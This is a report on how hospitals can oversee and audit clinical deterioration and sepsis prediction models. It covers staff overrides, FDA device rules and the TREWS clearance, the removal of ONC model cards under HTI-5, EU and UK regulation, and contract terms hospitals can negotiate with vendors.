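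Calling for help should be easier than cancelling a response. The results from Toronto support this, because disagreement between a clinician and the model was a sign of danger whichever of them rated the risk higher. An override should therefore postpone the next step and schedule another check rather than close the case.

The form should take less than a minute, or staff will click the first reason on the list. It could offer a few choices, such as "wrong reading", "expected for this patient", "already treating" and "other", with space for a short note. The software should attach the stored score and inputs automatically. It should also let staff report a suspected fault without overriding anything.

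The nurse in charge should read the ward's overrides before the end of each shift, in case a patient needs another look. Reports of wrong or missing data should go to the IT team the same day. Every week, the doctor responsible for the score should read all overrides that were followed by a deterioration within 24 hours, along with a random sample of the others. Reading only the overrides that preceded a deterioration would make staff's judgement look worse than it is, and could discourage them from using it.

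Anyone who reports a problem should get a reply from a named person within a week. The reply should say whether there was a fault and what, if anything, will change. A nurse who reports a broken oxygen field and hears nothing has little reason to report the next fault. If several nurses have the same problem, the whole ward should get the reply.

The team that introduced CoMET held regular follow-up sessions, which became quarterly after the first few months. Staff brought cases of patients who had deteriorated, and the group looked for missed chances to act on a rising score. This is a good way to teach staff what a score can do, but such cases tend to make the score look right. The sessions should also include false alerts, patients the model missed, and overrides that turned out to be correct.

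The hospital can use its records of overrides to check whether they are safe. If 4% of patients deteriorate within a day after an override, compared with 15% after staff accept an alert, the staff are probably good at recognising false alerts. The true difference may be larger, because treatment will have prevented some events among patients whose alerts were accepted. If the rates are about the same, staff may be overriding alerts because they are busy rather than because the patients are safe. The hospital should then compare overrides on quiet and busy shifts before it attributes the problem to poor judgement.

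## What must be disclosed, and who enforces it

If a nurse reports that a score doesn't seem to account for a patient's oxygen, the hospital may need the vendor to explain why. From 28 December 2026, no federal rule gives US hospitals a general right to see how a vendor built and tested a predictive score. They can demand any information their contracts entitle them to. If the FDA has cleared the software as a medical device, they can also read its labelling and a public summary of the evidence. A hospital that stores its scores can measure their accuracy without the vendor's help, as researchers did with Epic's deterioration index.

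### When software is exempt from device regulation

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software that meets four criteria does not count as a medical device, so its developer doesn't need FDA clearance. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's guide to the criteria.

| To be exempt, software must | Software that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and diagnostic tests | A bedside monitor that reads an ECG, or the Hypotension Prediction Index, which reads a blood pressure wave |
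| 2. Display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline | A tool that relies on data with no accepted medical meaning |
| 3. Support a health professional's decision or recommend one | Software that assigns intensive-care beds by itself |
| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it | A score whose reasons the doctor cannot check |

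The fourth criterion is usually the hardest for deterioration scores to meet. A nurse can check a NEWS2 total, but no doctor can check an eCARTv5 score in the same way. AgileMD obtained FDA clearance for eCARTv5. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and tell users when a patient's information is missing.

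The trial of explanations by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that a doctor may still miss an error even with all this information. Software could therefore meet the fourth criterion without making doctors much better at catching its mistakes.

The developer initially decides whether its product is exempt, and the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale. A hospital should ask the vendor for the FDA clearance number or a written explanation of how the product meets each criterion for exemption.

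### Did the FDA loosen the rule for urgent alerts?

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions fails the third criterion. In January 2026 it removed most of that text and put a similar warning under the fourth criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now says such software "may not" allow a professional to independently review the basis of its recommendation. The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

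Some vendors may read this as a relaxation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner said the new guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA did loosen the third criterion in another way, by more clearly allowing software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The words "may not" also seem to leave room for exceptions. A vendor could argue that a nurse can review an urgent alert in seconds if it shows the patient is breathing 36 times a minute.

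The other reading, that very little has changed, is more convincing because the FDA kept time-critical alarms among its examples of software that is a device. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so an urgent alert that fails the fourth is still a device even if it now passes the third. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach is the same. The National Law Review also found a passage in which time-critical software still fails the third criterion, though the FDA may have left it in by mistake.

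The FDA did not specify which decisions are time-critical in either its 2022 or its 2026 guidance, and it issued the 2026 guidance without asking for public comments. Suppose a score predicts sepsis within 24 hours. A vendor could plausibly call it non-urgent if it only adds names to a list that doctors read each morning, but that is much harder to argue if it pages a rapid response nurse. The guidance is also not binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

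### What FDA records show about TREWS and Epic

The FDA cleared the sepsis flag in TREWS on 30 April 2026, nearly 14 months after receiving Bayesian Health's application, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. The clearance is based on "substantial equivalence", meaning that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Clearance does not require a trial showing that the device saves lives.

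The FDA's public summary (2026) describes a test on 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out patients who were clearly free of sepsis. Doctors then reviewed the records of all the others and found 233 cases of sepsis.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that the device flagged | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Encounters without sepsis that it left unflagged | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8–90.2% |
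| Flags that were correct | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0–13.2% |

The company had set a target in advance of keeping the lower end of the confidence interval above 80% for both of the first two measures. The device missed that target on the first measure. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the "totality" of its performance, including the share of individual flags that were correct.

That decision is defensible, since 79.4% is close to 80% and the device would have needed little improvement to be useful, but a buyer should know about it. The test also counted a flag as correct if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, including some time after onset, so the 79.4% does not show how often staff would get a warning before sepsis began. About one in nine flags was correct, or about one in five when counted by flagged encounter.

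The comparison device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software monitors every adult patient continuously and uses 115 inputs, compared with 22 for Sepsis ImmunoScore. The FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness. They do raise a new question for hospitals, though, because software that monitors every adult patient can produce many more false alerts.

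The summary also lists patients for whom nobody has validated the device, including children, patients in labour or maternity units, and anyone who has had surgery in the past 90 minutes. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 sepsis cases they could easily have missed a difference in a small group. Bayesian has a plan to monitor the device and tell users how it performs. The summary does not give the results that would trigger a correction, so a hospital should ask for them.

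Epic has supplied its sepsis model and deterioration index to hospitals without FDA clearance. Bayesian Health called its product the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get this kind of clearance. If that is right, Epic's sepsis model, which scores patients every 15 minutes, had no such clearance in May 2026. The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether the model is exempt or is a device that should have clearance. On the stricter reading of the guidance, a sepsis alert that sends staff straight to the bedside is probably a device. Hospitals have no FDA summary for the Epic models like the one for Bayesian's product, so they have relied more on a different federal rule.

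### The federal "model card"

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of hospitals had such software in 2024. In January of that year, ONC (2024) published a rule, HTI-1, that required developers of certified software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied with it.

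Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. They had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, often called a model card, covering:

- who developed and paid for the tool, and what its output means
- its intended use, patients and users, and the uses the developer warned against
- whose records the developer trained it on, and how well those patients represented the people it would be used for
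- what the developer did to make it fair
- who had validated it externally, and on which patients
- how accurate and fair it was in tests, and whether anyone had studied its effect on patients
- how the developer would monitor and update it.

Users had to be able to access a plain-language description on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of each tool and review this work every year.

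The duty had important gaps. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it covered tools that came with the certified record system. It therefore did not reach a company selling its own sepsis alert directly to a hospital. Developers could mark some items, including external validation, as unavailable. ONC also set no minimum accuracy, so a model with an AUROC of 0.63 could comply if its developer described it properly.

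### Why ONC removed it

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card, and it published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, developers no longer have to provide the source attributes or carry out the related risk management. ONC kept this change but dropped many of its other proposals after receiving more than 6,400 comments, and it removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

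ONC's main reason was developers' reports that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, according to the National Law Review. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports. The government expects HTI-5 to save about $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost.

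The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician groups objected that ONC was leaving them to vet the software themselves. Some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the model cards were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software.

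ONC is probably right that few nurses read a model card in the middle of a shift, although its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" But the hospital committee that decides whether to buy or switch off a model needs the information on the card, even if it opens each card only once a year. The number of clinicians who click on a card is a poor measure of its value, and the companies reporting the low numbers were the ones that had to produce the cards. A better test would have been whether hospitals with good cards found more faults or chose better models, but there is little evidence on that.

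ONC's other argument also leaves a gap, because the FDA does not review tools that are exempt from device regulation, and the non-discrimination rule does not cover errors that affect all groups equally.

Certified developers must still have a quality management system, and they still may not block the exchange of patients' health information. This ban may help a hospital get stored scores out of a vendor's system, but probably not the model's validation results. A separate certification rule, which HTI-5 does not change, limits developers' power to stop customers from discussing problems with usability, security or user experience. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

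Without the duty, developers can still keep their existing cards. Hospitals should save copies to help them check whether a model has changed since they bought it.

### The US non-discrimination rule

A 2024 regulation explicitly applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the ban on discrimination in federally funded health programmes, to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper scores as well as software, so it includes both a SOFA-based plan for rationing ventilators and a machine-learning alert.

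Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the part on decision tools in place. ONC was still relying on that part a year later.

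The duty to search for tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss some biased ones. SOFA, for example, overstated the risk of death for Black patients even though it did not use race as an input. A hospital that used SOFA to ration beds could still break the general ban on discrimination, but checking the tool's inputs for race would not reveal the problem.

The rule also puts the duty on the hospital, though the vendor often has the information. In 2024, ONC told clinicians that the source attributes could help them comply with the non-discrimination rule. It then cited that rule as a reason for removing the attributes, which leaves hospitals with the same legal duty but less information. When the Office for Civil Rights judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it considers the hospital's size and whether the developer gave it information about possible discrimination. A small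 hospital whose vendor withholds that information might therefore escape blame without its patients being any safer.

None of these federal rules requires a hospital to tell patients that a score affected their care. Some states go further. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, although in an emergency they can do so later.

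### The European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and it goes into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Most deterioration scores would need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's technical documents. The hospital usually can't see those documents, so it may not be able to examine the evidence itself.

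The AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include emergency healthcare patient triage systems and AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The first category clearly covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether it covers software that ranks ward patients for intensive care, but such software would often fall under the second.

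The manufacturer of a high-risk system must give the hospital instructions that include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The system must keep logs automatically, and the people who oversee it must be able to override or stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

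If a system is on the Act's list, patients must be told when it helps make a decision about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role if the decision significantly affects them. These rights do not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

These duties do not apply yet, so European hospitals have to rely on device law and their contracts for most of this information. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). National authorities will enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

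### The UK and voluntary guidance

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, and since June 2025 it has required manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor their products more closely after sale. But the older British classification rules let makers of some decision-support software certify it themselves.

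Hospitals in England can also use two mandatory NHS safety standards. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. Under DCB0160, the hospital must do the same for its use of the software. A hazard log should show whether the manufacturer considered a missing oxygen value or an undelivered alert, and what it did about them, so it is more useful for finding such faults than a single AUROC.

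In the US, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance process, check AI tools for bias, monitor them after launch and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The coalition also has a model card that hospitals could use in place of the federal one, but vendors can refuse to fill it in. Hospitals do not lose their accreditation for ignoring the guidance.

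### Matching errors to information

Hospitals already hold much of what they need to find errors. The table shows where they depend on somebody else.

| Error | Information that would expose it | Who holds it | Does a rule compel its release to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Stored scores, alerts and patients' outcomes | Hospital, if it can export the scores | Not in general; the FDA publishes some results for cleared devices |
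| Missed patients | Records of patients who deteriorated without an alert | Hospital | No release needed |
| More errors in one group | Results by group at the threshold in use | Hospital for its own patients, vendor for others | US: no; EU: where appropriate, once the AI Act's duties apply |
| Inflated validation results | Definition of the event, exclusions and timing of scores | Vendor | US: only what the FDA summary contains; EU: accuracy figures, but not the full study |
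| Learning from past bed decisions | Prediction target and description of the training records | Vendor | US: no longer; EU: partly, once the AI Act's duties apply |
| Broken data feed | List of inputs, their sources and a log of missing values | Vendor and hospital IT team | US: no; EU: some logs, once the AI Act's duties apply |
| Change after an update | Version history and test results for each version | Vendor | US: device makers must document changes, but have no general duty to give hospitals the full history |
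| Undelivered alerts | Logs from each step between the score and the phone | Hospital, vendor and messaging company | No general duty |
| Fault already found elsewhere | Complaints and incident reports from other hospitals | Vendor and regulator | Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA; exempt software has no such duty |

Very little of this information is a valuable trade secret. Vendors have good reason to protect a model's weights and code, since a competitor could copy them. But a hospital can measure sensitivity without the weights, and it needs only the list of inputs to notice that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, which might show that clinicians already suspect sepsis. Churpek and colleagues published every variable in eCARTv5, although a company sells the model. The FDA summary for Bayesian's model includes its error rates and the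 target it missed, but not its weights. If a dispute depends on the code, an independent expert can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

A better objection is that a small company may struggle to document 31 attributes for every model and update, and a long form full of vague answers helps nobody. But removing the requirement also creates work. Suppose a vendor needs 300 hours to document a model properly. If 100 hospitals each spend 20 hours getting the same information through emails and meetings, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the vendor has to answer them all. ONC could have kept a shorter list with the prediction target, inputs, exclusions, error rates by group and version history. That would have avoided much of the work and kept most of the items hospitals need to find errors.

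ONC disputed that hospitals would necessarily pay more. It argued that they probably already pay for the removed functions and that separate charges could make the cost clearer, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). But ONC assumed that developers would invest their savings instead of lowering prices, so a hospital could pay extra for a document that used to come with the software.

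### Terms to put in the contract

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs or renews a contract. These terms would cover most of the gaps in the table:

- **Regulatory status.** The vendor gives the FDA clearance number, or explains in writing why the product is exempt, and tells the hospital if that changes.
- **Model card.** The vendor supplies the former federal attributes, the full list of inputs and the exact prediction target, and updates them with every version.
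- **Validation.** The vendor reports how many patients it excluded and why, and gives sensitivity and PPV at several thresholds, both per admission and per score, with results for different groups.
- **Silent running.** The hospital can run the model silently on its own patients for at least two months before it pays the full price or switches on any alerts.
- **Stored data.** The hospital can export every score with its inputs, time, version and alert status, at no extra charge, and keeps this right for two years after the contract ends.
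- **Updates.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, inputs or default threshold, and lets the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. Urgent safety fixes can go in sooner.
- **Faults.** The vendor reports a fault that could affect patients within 24 hours of confirming it, even if another customer found it, and identifies the affected patients as soon as it can.
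- **Freedom to report.** The hospital may publish its results and discuss errors with other hospitals, researchers and regulators.
- **Switching off.** The hospital may turn the model off at any time without a penalty, and may end the contract if the vendor does not correct a serious fault by an agreed date.

In the Philips case, the fault clause would have brought doctors the news months earlier, along with a list of their affected patients.

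A large health system can probably get most of these terms, but a small rural hospital that buys its record software from a dominant vendor has much less bargaining power. Such hospitals would do better to negotiate together, using one standard contract and sharing the documents they receive. If the vendor will agree to only two terms, the hospital should choose the rights to export its stored data and to switch the model off. It can then find many of the errors itself and stop using the model if the vendor won't fix them.
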